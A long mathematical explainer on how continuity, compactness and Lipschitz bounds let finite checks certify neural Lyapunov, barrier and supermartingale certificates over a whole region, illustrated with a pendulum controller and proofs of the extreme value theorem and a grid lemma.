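# How continuity, compactness and Lipschitz bounds certify neural network functions over a whole region

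## What is a neural certificate, and why is testing samples not enough?

A neural certificate is a neural network that forms part of a proof about another system, usually a machine under automatic control. The network takes the machine's current state as input and returns a number. If these numbers satisfy certain inequalities at every point of a region, a theorem of control theory guarantees that the machine is stable or safe there. Control engineers call any such function a certificate function, and they used them long before neural networks. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), notes that there has been no general and scalable method for finding certificate functions, which is why researchers began to train networks for the purpose. But training checks the inequalities at only finitely many points, so it can't show that they hold throughout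 the region, as the theorem requires.

### A pendulum and its controller

Picture a rod with a weight at its top end and a motor at the hinge below. Two numbers describe its condition at any moment: the tilt θ away from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. The pair x = (θ, ω) is the state, and the set of all such pairs is the state space. A controller π is a rule that turns each state into a motor torque u = π(x). It can be a formula or a neural network. With mass M, rod length ℓ, friction b and gravitational acceleration G, the pendulum in the survey by Dawson and colleagues moves according to

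θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = (G/ℓ) sin θ − (b/Mℓ²) ω + u/(Mℓ²),

where a dot means the rate of change over time. Once π(x) replaces u, the motion depends on the state alone, and we can write it as ẋ = f(x). This is the closed-loop system.

Suppose the controller cancels gravity and friction and then pushes back towards upright, so that in suitable units ω̇ = −θ − ω. To show that the pendulum settles, take the function

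V(θ, ω) = 1.5θ² + θω + ω².

V is zero at the upright rest state and positive everywhere else, like an energy. By the chain rule, its rate of change is (3θ + ω)ω + (θ + 2ω)(−θ − ω) = −θ² − ω². So V falls along every motion until the pendulum is upright and still, and we can prove this without simulating any trajectories. If the controller and V are neural networks, the same properties may well hold, but we can't prove them with a line of algebra.

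### Three kinds of certificate

The function V above is a Lyapunov function. In general, for a rest state x₀, the conditions are V(x₀) = 0, and at every other state of the region

V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0.

Here ∇V is the gradient, the vector of slopes of V in each direction, and its product with f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The conditions prove asymptotic stability, which means that trajectories that start near x₀ stay near it and converge to it. On a bounded region, the guarantee covers the states in any set {V ≤ c} that lies wholly inside the region, since a trajectory cannot leave such a set while V is falling. If V never rises but does not always fall, the conditions prove only a weaker stability, in which trajectories that start near x₀ stay near it but may not converge to it.

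A barrier function h proves safety, which here means that the system never enters a stated set of unsafe states. Dawson and colleagues use the convention that h ≤ 0 marks the safe side (some authors reverse the sign). The function must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one, and it must satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) ≤ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, this makes the rate of change at most zero, so no trajectory can cross. Say the pendulum must never tilt beyond 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The function h = V − 0.3 works for every start with V ≤ 0.3, because wherever V ≤ 0.3 the tilt is below 0.49, and with α(h) = h/2 the inequality holds in the whole plane. Any Lyapunov function yields barrier functions in this way.

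Systems with random disturbances need a third kind, the supermartingale certificate. Let time run in steps, and let x⁺ be the next state, which now depends on chance. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, require a continuous function V that is nowhere negative and satisfies

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state outside a target set, for a single ε > 0. E stands for the expected value over the disturbance. A pendulum in gusty air never comes fully to rest, so the target is a small set around upright, which the system must be unable to leave once inside. The certificate then proves that the system converges to the target with probability 1, and that the expected number of steps to reach it is at most V(x)/ε from a start at x. With V(x) = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 100 steps on average.

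### The slack function

We can write each of these conditions as g(x) > 0 by moving everything to one side, where g is called the slack function. The condition holds at x exactly when g(x) is positive, and the certificate is valid when g is positive throughout the relevant region K.

| Condition | Slack function g(x) | Region K |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov, size | V(x) | the states to certify, without a small ball around x₀ |
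| Lyapunov, decrease | −∇V(x)·f(x) | the same |
| Barrier, starting states | −h(x) | the starting states |
| Barrier, unsafe states | h(x) | the unsafe states |
| Barrier, no crossing | −α(h(x)) − ∇h(x)·f(x) | the states to certify |
| Supermartingale, expected decrease | V(x) − E[V(x⁺)] | the states outside the target set |

Where two conditions apply to the same region, g can be the smaller of the two slacks. For barriers, the slack form is slightly stricter than the textbook condition, which permits equality. It is slightly weaker for supermartingales, because a positive g guarantees only some decrease at each state, while the definition requires the same ε at every state.

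We leave out the small ball around the rest state x₀ because V(x₀) and f(x₀) are both zero, so both Lyapunov slacks vanish at x₀ and get arbitrarily small near it. Lechner and colleagues report that some researchers assume in advance that a neighbourhood of the rest state is stable, while others check the conditions only away from it. Lechner and colleagues avoid the problem because their target set has an interior. For the pendulum, let K be the ring of states whose distance from upright rest is between 0.1 and 1. The decrease slack is θ² + ω², and its smallest value on K is 0.01, on the inner circle.

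### Continuity, norms, compact sets and Lipschitz bounds

A function g is continuous at x if, for every tolerance, its values stay within that tolerance of g(x) at all points close enough to x. For example, x² is continuous, but a function that steps from 0 to 1 is not. A network is continuous whenever its activation functions are, but a slack function may also contain the network's gradient. In a network of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), the gradient jumps where a unit switches on, and the Lyapunov decrease slack can jump there too. Smooth activations such as tanh avoid these jumps. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) keeps ReLU units but splits the region into pieces on which the network is affine (linear plus a constant), so the gradient is constant on each piece.

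We measure distances between states with a norm, which gives the length of a vector. The vector (3, −4) has length 7 in the 1-norm (add the absolute values), 5 in the Euclidean norm and 4 in the maximum norm (take the largest absolute value).

In finite-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. Bounded means that it fits inside some ball, and closed means that it contains its own edge points. The interval [0, 1] is compact, but removing the endpoint 0 makes it non-compact. The pendulum's ring is compact because it includes both of its boundary circles. If we had removed only the upright state, the set would not be closed.

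The Lipschitz constant of g is the smallest number L such that

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the set.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the steepest average slope between any two points. For 3x it is 3. The function √x is continuous on [0, 1] but has no Lipschitz constant there, because its graph becomes vertical at 0. On the pendulum's ring, θ² + ω² has constant 2 in the Euclidean norm and about 2.83 in the maximum norm, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless its norm is stated. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper bound on the constant, so 2, 5 and 100 are all valid Euclidean bounds for θ² + ω², but 1.9 is not. The steepest slope among a set of samples can't serve as a bound, because it is never higher than L and may be lower.

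Neural certificates rely on mathematics from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. For Rudolf Lipschitz's inequality, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lipschitz condition* cites his 1864 paper on trigonometric series. MacTutor's *Rudolf Otto Sigismund Lipschitz* gives the inequality's best-known use as guaranteeing that a differential equation has a unique solution. In 1877, Karl Weierstrass rigorously proved the theorem on continuous functions that later led to the notion of compactness. *A pedagogical history of compactness* (2010) traces the essential ideas of compactness to Bernard Bolzano's work of 1817 and their generalisation to Maurice Fréchet's thesis of 1906. Aleksandr Lyapunov published his stability theory in 1892. In the account by Dawson and colleagues, Prokhorov proposed a neural Lyapunov function in 1994 and Serpen framed the search for one as an optimisation problem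 in 2005, but neither gave a demonstration. Practical work began in 2018, when Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause certified a simulated pendulum under a given controller. Chang, Roohi and Gao then trained the controller and certificate together.

### Why passing every sample proves nothing

Training usually draws many states at random, measures how much the candidate violates each condition at those states, and adjusts the network to reduce the average violation. For their pendulum, Dawson and colleagues used 10,000 states and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They warn that a loss of zero does not guarantee that the certificate is valid. *Hyperlyve* repeats this warning, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) still lists the missing guarantee as a particularly important challenge for learned certificates.

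To see how badly sampling can fail, let K be the interval [0, 1] and test g at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Suppose all 1,001 values equal 1. The constant function g = 1 fits these results. So does

g(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, 1 − |x − c|/w), with c = 0.0005 and w = 0.0004.

This second function equals 1 except in a notch between the first two samples, where it dips to −1. It is continuous, and a network with three ReLU units can reproduce it exactly. A finer grid does not help, because a notch fits between any finite set of sample points if w is small enough. The same construction works in any number of dimensions with ‖x − c‖ in place of |x − c|. So if we know only that g is continuous, no finite number of correct samples proves that g is positive on K, or even makes it likely without an assumption about which functions are likely.

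Random samples can be enough to find large violations in low dimensions, but they can easily miss them in higher dimensions. Dawson and colleagues also train a barrier function for a satellite with six state variables, using 100,000 uniformly drawn states. Suppose a candidate like this fails on a cube one tenth as wide as the region in every direction. The cube fills only a millionth of the volume, so 100,000 uniform draws would miss it entirely about 90 per cent of the time. If N fresh random samples all pass, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the violations fill less than about 3/N of the volume. However, a controlled system does not visit states uniformly at random, and its trajectories may repeatedly pass through the states where the candidate fails.

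Such violations occur in practice, even in very small problems. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) study the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y on a disc of radius 100, using a network with four trainable weights and two hidden units that square their inputs. Their first candidate satisfied the Lyapunov conditions at every random sample, but a solver that checks the whole disc found a state where the conditions failed. They added this state to the samples and retrained. The new candidate passed on the enlarged set, but the solver found a different violation. After another round, the solver proved that the third candidate satisfied the conditions everywhere on the disc. This alternation between training and checking is called a learner-verifier loop.

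Searching for violations deliberately, for example by gradient descent on g, is better than waiting for random samples to land on one. But failing to find a violation doesn't prove there are none, because g can have many local minima. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) notes that a complete search requires finding the global minimum of a highly nonconvex function, an NP-hard task with no known efficient general algorithm. Yarbrough and colleagues prove a matching hardness result, co-NP-completeness, for piecewise-affine neural Lyapunov functions. This difficulty explains why researchers still use empirical checks. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) acknowledges that sampling gives no formal guarantee, but it scales to systems on which stricter methods fail, and several earlier works relied on it.

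The samples alone don't limit how fast g can change between them. To fall from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.0004, g needs a slope of 5,000. If a tester could prove that g never changes faster than, say, 10 per unit of distance, no such notch could exist, and the same 1,001 samples would be enough to certify g over the whole region.

If the slack function g is continuous and positive at every point of a compact set K, the extreme value theorem guarantees that it has a positive minimum on K. This minimum is the margin m, and a supermartingale certificate needs a positive margin by definition. A Lipschitz bound makes it possible to prove with finitely many checks that g is positive on all of K. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) proves the Lyapunov decrease condition from samples and such a bound, but reports that the number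 of evenly spaced samples tends to be huge.

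## When does a strict inequality at every point give one margin for the whole set?

A slack function g can be positive at every point of a region K and still come arbitrarily close to zero. A check with a fixed error then cannot confirm the inequality everywhere, because g is smaller than that error at some points. If g is continuous and K is compact, the extreme value theorem implies that a g that is positive everywhere on K is also bounded away from zero there.

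### The theorem and its proof

Let K be a non-empty compact set and let g be a continuous real-valued function on K. By the extreme value theorem, g has a smallest value on K, meaning that K contains a point x* with g(x*) ≤ g(x) for every x in K. Applying the theorem to −g shows that g also has a largest value. Bernard Bolzano proved the case of an interval in the 1830s, in a work not published until 1930.

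For the proof, let m be the infimum of g on K, the largest number that no value of g lies below. If g has no lower bound on K, let m = −∞. We don't yet know whether g equals m at any point of K.

We first choose a minimising sequence. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, some point x_k in K has g(x_k) < m + 1/k, since otherwise m + 1/k would be a lower bound larger than m. (If m = −∞, we choose x_k with g(x_k) < −k instead.) The values g(x_k) then tend to m, although the points x_k may not converge.

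Next, we use the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem to extract a convergent subsequence. K is bounded, so it fits inside a box. If we cut the box in half along every side, at least one of the smaller boxes contains x_k for infinitely many k. We keep that box, cut it again, and continue. The boxes shrink to a single point x*, and taking one x_k from each box, with k increasing, gives a subsequence that converges to x*. Since K is closed, x* belongs to K.

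Finally, because g is continuous and the points of the subsequence tend to x*, the values of g at those points tend to g(x*). These values also tend to m, so g(x*) = m, which shows that m is finite.

The corollary that matters for certificates is that if g is positive at every point of K, it is positive at the minimizer x*, so m = g(x*) > 0 and g(x) ≥ m for all x in K.

The hypothesis is that for every x there is an ε > 0, which may depend on x, such that g(x) ≥ ε. The conclusion is that there is a single ε > 0 such that g(x) ≥ ε for every x. Swapping the order of "for every x" and "there is an ε" is usually a mistake. For example, everybody has a birthday, but there is no one day on which everybody was born. The swap is valid here because g is continuous and the set is compact.

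A second proof shows more clearly where finiteness is used. By continuity, each point x of K has an open ball around it on which g stays above g(x)/2. By an equivalent definition of compactness, finitely many of these balls cover K. So g stays above the smallest of the corresponding values g(x)/2, which is positive because there are only finitely many of them. With infinitely many balls, these values could tend to zero, as the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … does. The proof resembles a finite check in which the value of g at each centre gives a bound on the surrounding ball, but continuity alone doesn't tell us how large the balls are.

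### Breaking each hypothesis

The function g(x) = x is continuous and positive on the bounded set (0, 1], but its infimum there is 0, a value it never takes. The minimising sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0, which is not in the set, so the proof fails at the step that uses closedness.

The function g(x) = exp(−x) on [0, ∞) again has infimum 0, but here the domain is closed and unbounded. Every minimising sequence tends to infinity, so no subsequence converges. The same problem arises when a vehicle's position is unbounded. An engineer can restrict the certificate to a bounded region, but must then show that the vehicle stays inside it.

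A positive function on a compact set can still have infimum 0 if it is not continuous. On [0, 1], let g(0) = 1 and g(x) = x elsewhere. Every value is positive, but the infimum is 0. The sequence 1/k converges to 0, which is in the set, but the values g(1/k) tend to 0 while g(0) is 1. The Lyapunov decrease slack of a ReLU network can jump in the same way, so the uniform bound on the decrease in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* needs a continuously differentiable V.

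The last step of the proof needs only lower semicontinuity, a weaker condition than continuity, which means here that g(x*) is no larger than the limit of the values g(x_k). A function can therefore jump downwards at the limit point and still have a minimum. For a ReLU network, we can avoid the jumps by treating separately each of the finitely many closed pieces where the network is affine. The slack is continuous on each piece if we compute it with that piece's own gradient, including at the edges. If the slack defined this way is positive everywhere on every piece, then each piece has a positive minimum, and the smallest of these minima is a margin for K.

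Continuity and compactness are sufficient for a margin but not necessary. For example, the function 1 + x stays above 1 on (0, 1], although that set is not closed. Without compactness, however, we cannot infer a margin from positivity alone.

### Removing a target set

Supermartingale and reach-avoid certificates require a decrease only outside a target set T. Suppose T is closed, like a disc that includes its edge. Removing T from a compact region X leaves a set X \ T that contains points arbitrarily close to the edge of T but not the edge itself. This set is therefore not closed, and the slack in the decrease condition can shrink to zero towards the target, as x does towards 0 on (0, 1].

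This happens in a small system whose state is a number x in [0, 9]. The target is [0, 1], and at each step x⁺ = (x + 1)/2. Once inside the target, the system stays there. Let V(x) = x. The slack V(x) − V(x⁺) is (x − 1)/2, which is positive at every state outside the target. But starting from 9, the state goes to 5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on. Its distance to the target halves at each step and never reaches zero. V falls by 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and these decreases add up to only 8, so V can keep falling forever without the system reaching the target.

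Requiring the decrease everywhere outside the interior of T fixes this, because the checked set then includes the boundary of the target. This set is compact, since removing an open set from a compact set leaves a compact set. In the example, the condition must now hold at x = 1, where the slack is 0, so V correctly fails the test. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) states its decrease condition in this form, with a strict inequality and no ε. It also defines the unsafe set as X without the interior of the safe set, which makes the unsafe set compact too.

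The other option is to put the margin into the definition. Neustroev (2026), in a set of slides on certificates for noisy systems, requires the expected rate of change of V to be at most −ε outside the target and unsafe sets. Lechner and colleagues also require a single ε outside their target. If the slack is continuous on a compact X and the target T lies in the interior of X, requiring some margin ε > 0 outside T is equivalent to requiring a strict inequality outside the interior of T. The strict inequality gives a margin by the extreme value theorem. Conversely, if the slack is at least ε everywhere outside T, it is also at least ε on the edge of T, because every point of the edge is a limit of points outside T.

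### What one margin proves about arrival time

With a single ε, the system in the last example could not have kept approaching forever. Suppose V is nowhere negative and its expected value falls by at least ε at each step taken outside the target. Let N be the random number of steps until arrival, and stop the process once it arrives. Step j + 1 takes place outside the target with probability P(N > j), so it lowers the expected value of V by at least ε·P(N > j). After k steps,

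E[V] ≤ V(x₀) − ε [P(N > 0) + P(N > 1) + … + P(N > k − 1)].

The left side can't be negative, so the sum in brackets is at most V(x₀)/ε however large k is. As k grows, the sum tends to E[N], because a run that takes n steps counts in exactly n of the terms. Therefore

E[N] ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

Because the arrival time N has a finite average, the system arrives with probability 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that N is at least t is no more than V(x₀)/(εt). With V(x₀) = 10 and ε = 0.1, a run has at most a 10% chance of taking 1,000 steps or more.

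Lechner and colleagues add a bound that falls exponentially with t when each step is limited in size. Their theorem uses c as a limit on the distance between consecutive states, but the proof uses it as a limit on the change in V. In the formula, c should therefore be the largest change in V in one step, which is at most V's Lipschitz constant times the distance moved.

The same paper also uses compactness to deal with negative values of V. The argument above needs V to be non-negative, but a trained network can take negative values. Because V is continuous and X is compact, V has a finite lower bound, so adding a large enough constant makes it non-negative everywhere without changing any decrease. The verifier therefore has to check only the decrease condition to prove arrival with probability 1. A numerical bound on the arrival time also requires knowing the constant, because it adds to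 V(x₀).

The same reasoning works in continuous time, with a rate in place of a step. If the pendulum is released from rest at a tilt of 0.5 radians, V starts at 0.375. Since V only falls, the state stays within 0.74 of upright rest, and so within the outer circle of the ring. On the ring, V falls at a rate of at least 0.01, so the pendulum comes within 0.1 of upright rest in at most 37.5 time units. Solving the equations gives a time of about 2.9. The bound is loose because it applies the slow rate on the inner circle to the whole ring.

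### From a margin to a partition that succeeds

Kong and colleagues use the margin to prove that a finite check of a good enough certificate must eventually pass. Their systems move in continuous time under random noise, and the specification is to reach a goal set X_g before an unsafe set X_u with at least a stated probability. They adapt their conditions from a theorem by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*. For a starting set X₀ and a number β, the conditions are

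- V(x) ≥ 0 on the whole region X,
- V(x) ≤ 1 on X₀,
- V(x) ≥ β on X_u,
- 𝒢V(x) < 0 on X̄, which is X without the interior of X_u ∪ X_g.

𝒢V is the expected rate of change of V along the noisy motion. In one dimension, with drift f and noise of strength σ, it equals V′f + ½σ²V″. The second derivative appears because noise pushes the state both ways, which raises the average of V where V curves upwards. If all four conditions hold, the system reaches the goal before the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 gives at least 95 per cent.

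Kong and colleagues check the conditions by dividing X into cells and computing guaranteed bounds on V and 𝒢V over each cell. A cell passes if its bounds satisfy every condition that applies to it, and the certificate is valid if all the cells pass. Their Theorem 3 is a partial converse. If a fixed network satisfies all four conditions strictly, and the largest cell diameter tends to zero along a sequence of ever finer partitions, then every cell passes once the partition is fine enough.

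The proof begins by taking the least of four minima:

ε = min { min over X of V, min over X₀ of (1 − V), min over X_u of (V − β), min over X̄ of (−𝒢V) }.

All four sets are compact. All four functions are continuous, because V is twice continuously differentiable and the system's equations are continuous. Each function therefore attains its minimum on its set, by the extreme value theorem, and that minimum is positive because the function is positive at every point. The margin ε is the smallest of the four minima, so it is positive too. If the minima were 0.5, 0.3, 2 and 0.04, for example, ε would be 0.04.

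In at least one text version of the paper, the third minimum runs over X₀. It should run over X_u, and the argument is sound with that correction. On X₀, V is below 1 and β is above 1, so V − β is negative and ε could not be positive. The next line of the proof also has V ≥ β + ε on X_u. The same version writes X₀ for the unsafe set in the problem statement, so the error may come from typesetting or conversion.

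The second step deals with cells that straddle an edge. A cell that touches X₀ has to satisfy the condition for X₀ everywhere, including in the part outside X₀. By continuity, each inequality still holds with margin ε/2 on some open neighbourhood of its set. Small enough cells that touch the set lie inside this neighbourhood. Kong and colleagues state this without further proof, but it again follows from the extreme value theorem. The distance from a point of the compact set to the outside of the neighbourhood is continuous and positive, so it has a positive minimum, and any cell that touches the set and has a smaller diameter stays inside the neighbourhood.

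The theorem assumes that the computed bounds are sound and approach the true extremes of V and 𝒢V as the cells shrink. On a cell that touches X_u, the true values of V are at least β + ε/2. Once the computed lower bound is within ε/2 of the true minimum, it is at least β and the cell passes. The check for the decrease condition is slightly harder to pass because it requires the upper bound on 𝒢V to be at most −ε_gen, where ε_gen is a small number that the user chooses beforehand. The proof takes ε_gen < ε/2, which leaves ε/2 − ε_gen for the error of the bound.

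That restriction matters because the user picks ε_gen without knowing ε. The factor of one half is only a convenience, since any ε_gen below the minimum of −𝒢V on X̄ would work. If ε_gen is above that minimum, no partition will pass, even though the certificate is valid, because the cell containing the minimising point fails however small it is. A user who sees the same few cells fail at every refinement can't tell from this alone whether the certificate is wrong or ε_gen is too large.

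A similar theorem holds for Lyapunov functions of systems without noise. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* considers a compact region that leaves out the rest state. Strict decrease on the region gives a single β > 0 (a different β from the one above) such that V falls at a rate greater than β everywhere in it. Samples that are close enough together, with spacing proportional to β, therefore prove the decrease over the whole region. So a finite proof always exists for a fixed candidate that strictly satisfies its conditions on a compact set. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find such a candidate.

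### The rest state

For a Lyapunov function, the compact region must exclude the rest state x₀, where the decrease is zero for every V. The pendulum's decrease at distance r from upright rest is r², so shrinking the ring's inner radius from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the margin from 0.01 to 0.0001. If only the centre is removed from the disc, the decrease is positive everywhere but its infimum is 0.

A better choice of V doesn't help much. If V is smooth with its minimum at x₀, its gradient is zero there and grows at most in proportion to the distance r from x₀. If the system's velocity f is Lipschitz, it also grows at most in proportion to r, so the product of the two is at most a constant times r². Because this product is so small near the rest state, checking that neighbourhood takes a lot of computation.

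The margin vanishes because of the pendulum's own dynamics. By the arrival-time argument, a uniform decrease on the punctured disc would bring the pendulum to upright rest in a finite time. But the equations have a unique solution through each state, and the solution through x₀ stays there forever, so the pendulum converges to upright rest without ever reaching it from another state. Lyapunov's theorem for asymptotic stability requires strict decrease on the punctured region, which is not compact, while the margin argument needs a compact region. Four remedies try to address this mismatch, and they prove different things.

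The simplest option is to exclude a small ball around the rest point and claim nothing about what happens inside it. Chang, Roohi and Gao do this in their work on neural Lyapunov control. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* does it for numerical robustness, and in one group of tests it removes a ball of radius 0.1 from regions of radius 1, 5 and 10. The certificate then guarantees that the system ends up close to rest. For the pendulum, V is at most 0.0181 in the ball of radius 0.1, so V is no higher than that when a trajectory leaves the ball, and V then falls. All states with V ≤ 0.0181 lie within 0.162 of upright rest, so the pendulum eventually stays within that distance. Inside it, the pendulum might converge, circle forever or settle at a slight tilt.

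One can also assume, as Berkenkamp and colleagues and Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause do, that the system is stable in some neighbourhood of x₀. If that neighbourhood contains the excluded ball, every covered trajectory converges to x₀, because the margin forces it into the ball and the assumed stability then brings it to x₀. This result depends on the assumption, which a neural controller that behaves oddly near upright could violate.

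Lechner and colleagues instead change the goal from convergence to x₀ to convergence to a target set with an interior. In their experiments, the region contains the states with 1-norm at most 0.5, and the target contains those with 1-norm at most 0.2. Noisy systems need some such target. A continuous V has a minimum on a compact set X, and if the system never leaves X, neither V nor its expected value can decrease from the state where V is smallest. The decrease condition fails at that state, so the target must contain it. For example, with V = x², drift −x and noise of strength 0.2, the expected rate of change of V is −2x² + 0.04, which is negative only when |x| exceeds about 0.14.

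For this remedy, Lechner and colleagues assume that the system cannot leave the target once inside, and a user should check this separately. A reach-avoid specification does not need this assumption, because it only requires the system to reach the goal before the unsafe set, but it does not guarantee anything about what happens after that.

A separate local proof gives the strongest conclusion. Near x₀ a smooth system is almost linear, and for a stable linear system we can find a quadratic Lyapunov function by solving a set of linear equations. What remains is to bound the error of the linear approximation. Suppose the pendulum's controller cancels gravity imperfectly, which adds to f an error of length at most 0.5r² at distance r. The gradient of V has length at most 3.62r, so the error can reduce the decrease by at most 1.81r³, and

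−∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ r² − 1.81r³ = r²(1 − 1.81r).

This is positive for every r between 0 and 0.55. Dividing by r² removes the factor that vanishes, and the remaining factor is close to 1 near the rest state. The local proof covers the whole area within 0.162, and trajectories from the excluded ball stay in that area. Together with a certificate on the ring, it therefore proves convergence to upright rest itself. The quadratic function used near x₀ doesn't have to agree with the neural V used farther out. But the method needs a controller that is smooth at x₀, a stable linear approximation, and a proven bound on the error term. That bound may be hard to obtain for a large network or a system whose equations are unknown.

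I would choose the local proof when the equations are available and convergence to the exact rest state matters. For many machines, exact convergence doesn't matter, and a target region of useful size describes the requirement more accurately.

### The size and place of the minimum

The extreme value theorem can't certify a network by itself. It proves that m exists, but doesn't give its value or a point where g attains it. The proof keeps whichever box contains infinitely many terms of the minimising sequence, but gives no way to find that box or the sequence. The corollary also assumes that g is positive on all of K, which is what a verifier has to establish.

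Samples don't supply the missing number either. On [0, 1], consider

g(x) = 1 − 0.999 max(0, 1 − |x − 0.0005|/0.0004).

This is the notch from the previous section, made slightly shallower so that g stays positive. All 1,001 samples still equal 1, but g reaches its minimum, m = 0.001, between the first two sample points. The smallest sampled value is only an upper bound on m, and neither continuity nor compactness gives a numerical bound on how far g can fall between samples.

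## How does a Lipschitz bound turn finitely many checks into a proof?

The second proof of the extreme value theorem put a ball around each point of K on which g stays positive, but continuity alone did not give the size of the balls. A Lipschitz bound L gives a radius. If g is positive at a checked point x₁, it is also positive at every point closer to x₁ than g(x₁)/L. Crandall, Yates and Wilhelmi prove this in *Lyapunov Guarantees for Learned Policies* for the decrease of a Lyapunov function from one time step to the next. With L = 10 and g(x₁) = 1, a single evaluation shows that g is positive at every point less than 0.1 away. When finitely many such balls cover K, g is positive on all of K.

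### The grid lemma

The simplest approach gives every ball the same radius. Let x₁, …, x_N be finitely many checked points in K, and let r be their covering radius, the largest distance from any point of K to its nearest checked point. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for g on K, in the same norm that measures r. By the grid lemma, if g(x_i) > Lr at every checked point, then g is positive on K.

For the proof, take any x in K and let x_i be its nearest checked point. The distance between them is at most r, so

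g(x) ≥ g(x_i) − L‖x − x_i‖ ≥ g(x_i) − Lr > 0.

In the earlier example, the 1,001 samples on [0, 1] all have the value 1 and are 0.001 apart, so r = 0.0005. If we can prove that L = 10 is a valid bound, then Lr = 0.005 and g is at least 0.995 everywhere. Any bound below 2,000 would prove that g is positive. With a slope of 2,000, a function can fall from 1 to 0 halfway between two samples and return to 1 at the next one. So we cannot lower the threshold Lr unless we know more about g than L and the samples.

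*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) applies the lemma to contraction metrics, which certify that nearby trajectories converge towards each other. Preciado calls the check sound, meaning it never accepts a false certificate. Soundness depends on L being a true upper bound and on the checked points covering K.

Random points may leave gaps. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a network that estimates a machine's state from measurements, and enforces a strict Lyapunov decrease at sampled points. Under a regularity assumption, the decrease extends to a neighbourhood of each sample, but the guarantee that these neighbourhoods cover the domain is only probabilistic. If we scatter 1,000 random points over a square divided into 1,000 equal cells, we expect about 37 per cent of the cells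 to stay empty. A regular grid avoids this because we can calculate its covering radius exactly.

### The margin that a passed check proves

The proof of the lemma also gives a number. Let

s = min g(x_i) − Lr,

where the minimum runs over the checked points. Then g(x) ≥ s at every x in K. If the check passes, s is positive, because it is the smallest of finitely many positive numbers. So s is a proven lower bound on the margin m, and we obtain it without the extreme value theorem. K does not even have to be closed.

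For example, g(x) = x is positive on (0, 1] but has no positive margin, and the check correctly fails. Every point, however close to 0, must be within r of a checked point. Since there are only finitely many checked points, at least one of them is at most r. At that point, g is at most r, which equals Lr because L = 1.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) obtains the single ε that a supermartingale certificate needs by taking the smallest surplus over all the checked points. It uses the extreme value theorem for a second kind of certificate, in which the network represents the logarithm of V. A fixed decrease in the logarithm is a fixed percentage decrease in V, so the amount of the decrease could become arbitrarily small if V approached zero. The theorem guarantees that V has a positive minimum,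 so V always decreases by at least some fixed ε.

For a system with random disturbances, we usually can't compute g(x_i) exactly because it contains the expected value of a neural network. The lemma still works if we replace g(x_i) with a proven lower bound. Badings and colleagues divide the possible disturbances into cells, find an upper bound on the next value of V for each cell, and weight these bounds by the cells' probabilities. The weighted sum is an upper bound on the expected next value, which gives a lower bound on the slack.

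*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) applies the same idea to a system whose equations are partly unknown. The method estimates the next state from noisy measurements and uses the pessimistic end of a confidence interval in the check. The conclusion then holds with at least the probability chosen for the interval, provided the statistical model is well calibrated.

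### Three outcomes of refinement

A failed check doesn't show that the certificate is false, because the slack may be positive everywhere but smaller than Lr at some checked point. Preciado therefore describes the check as sound but not complete. We can reduce r by adding points, and the margin m determines what happens as r shrinks.

Conversely, if m is positive, the check passes once Lr < m. Every checked point x_i lies in K, so g(x_i) ≥ m > Lr, as the grid lemma requires. The positive margin from the extreme value theorem therefore guarantees that refining the grid eventually produces a passed check, and the Lipschitz bound makes that check a proof.

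If m is negative, refinement will eventually produce a counterexample. Let x* be a point where g equals m. The checked point x_i nearest to x* satisfies g(x_i) ≤ m + Lr, which is negative once Lr < −m. A counterexample may appear much sooner, since any checked point where g is negative is one.

If m is exactly zero, the check never passes, because a pass would prove a positive margin. No checked value is negative either. One example is g(x) = (x − 1/√2)² on [0, 1], with evenly spaced checks that include both endpoints. All the checked points are rational, so g is positive at each of them. The strict inequality g > 0 fails at 1/√2, but no such grid includes that point. If the condition only requires g ≥ 0, the certificate is valid, but the grid can't prove it.

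Preciado's version of the test allows equality, so g(x_i) ≥ Lr proves g ≥ 0. It can pass when m is zero, but only by coincidence. For g(x) = |x − ½| on [0, 1] with L = 1, the test passes with checks at 0 and 1, since both values equal Lr = ½. Adding a third check at ½, where g is 0, makes it fail.

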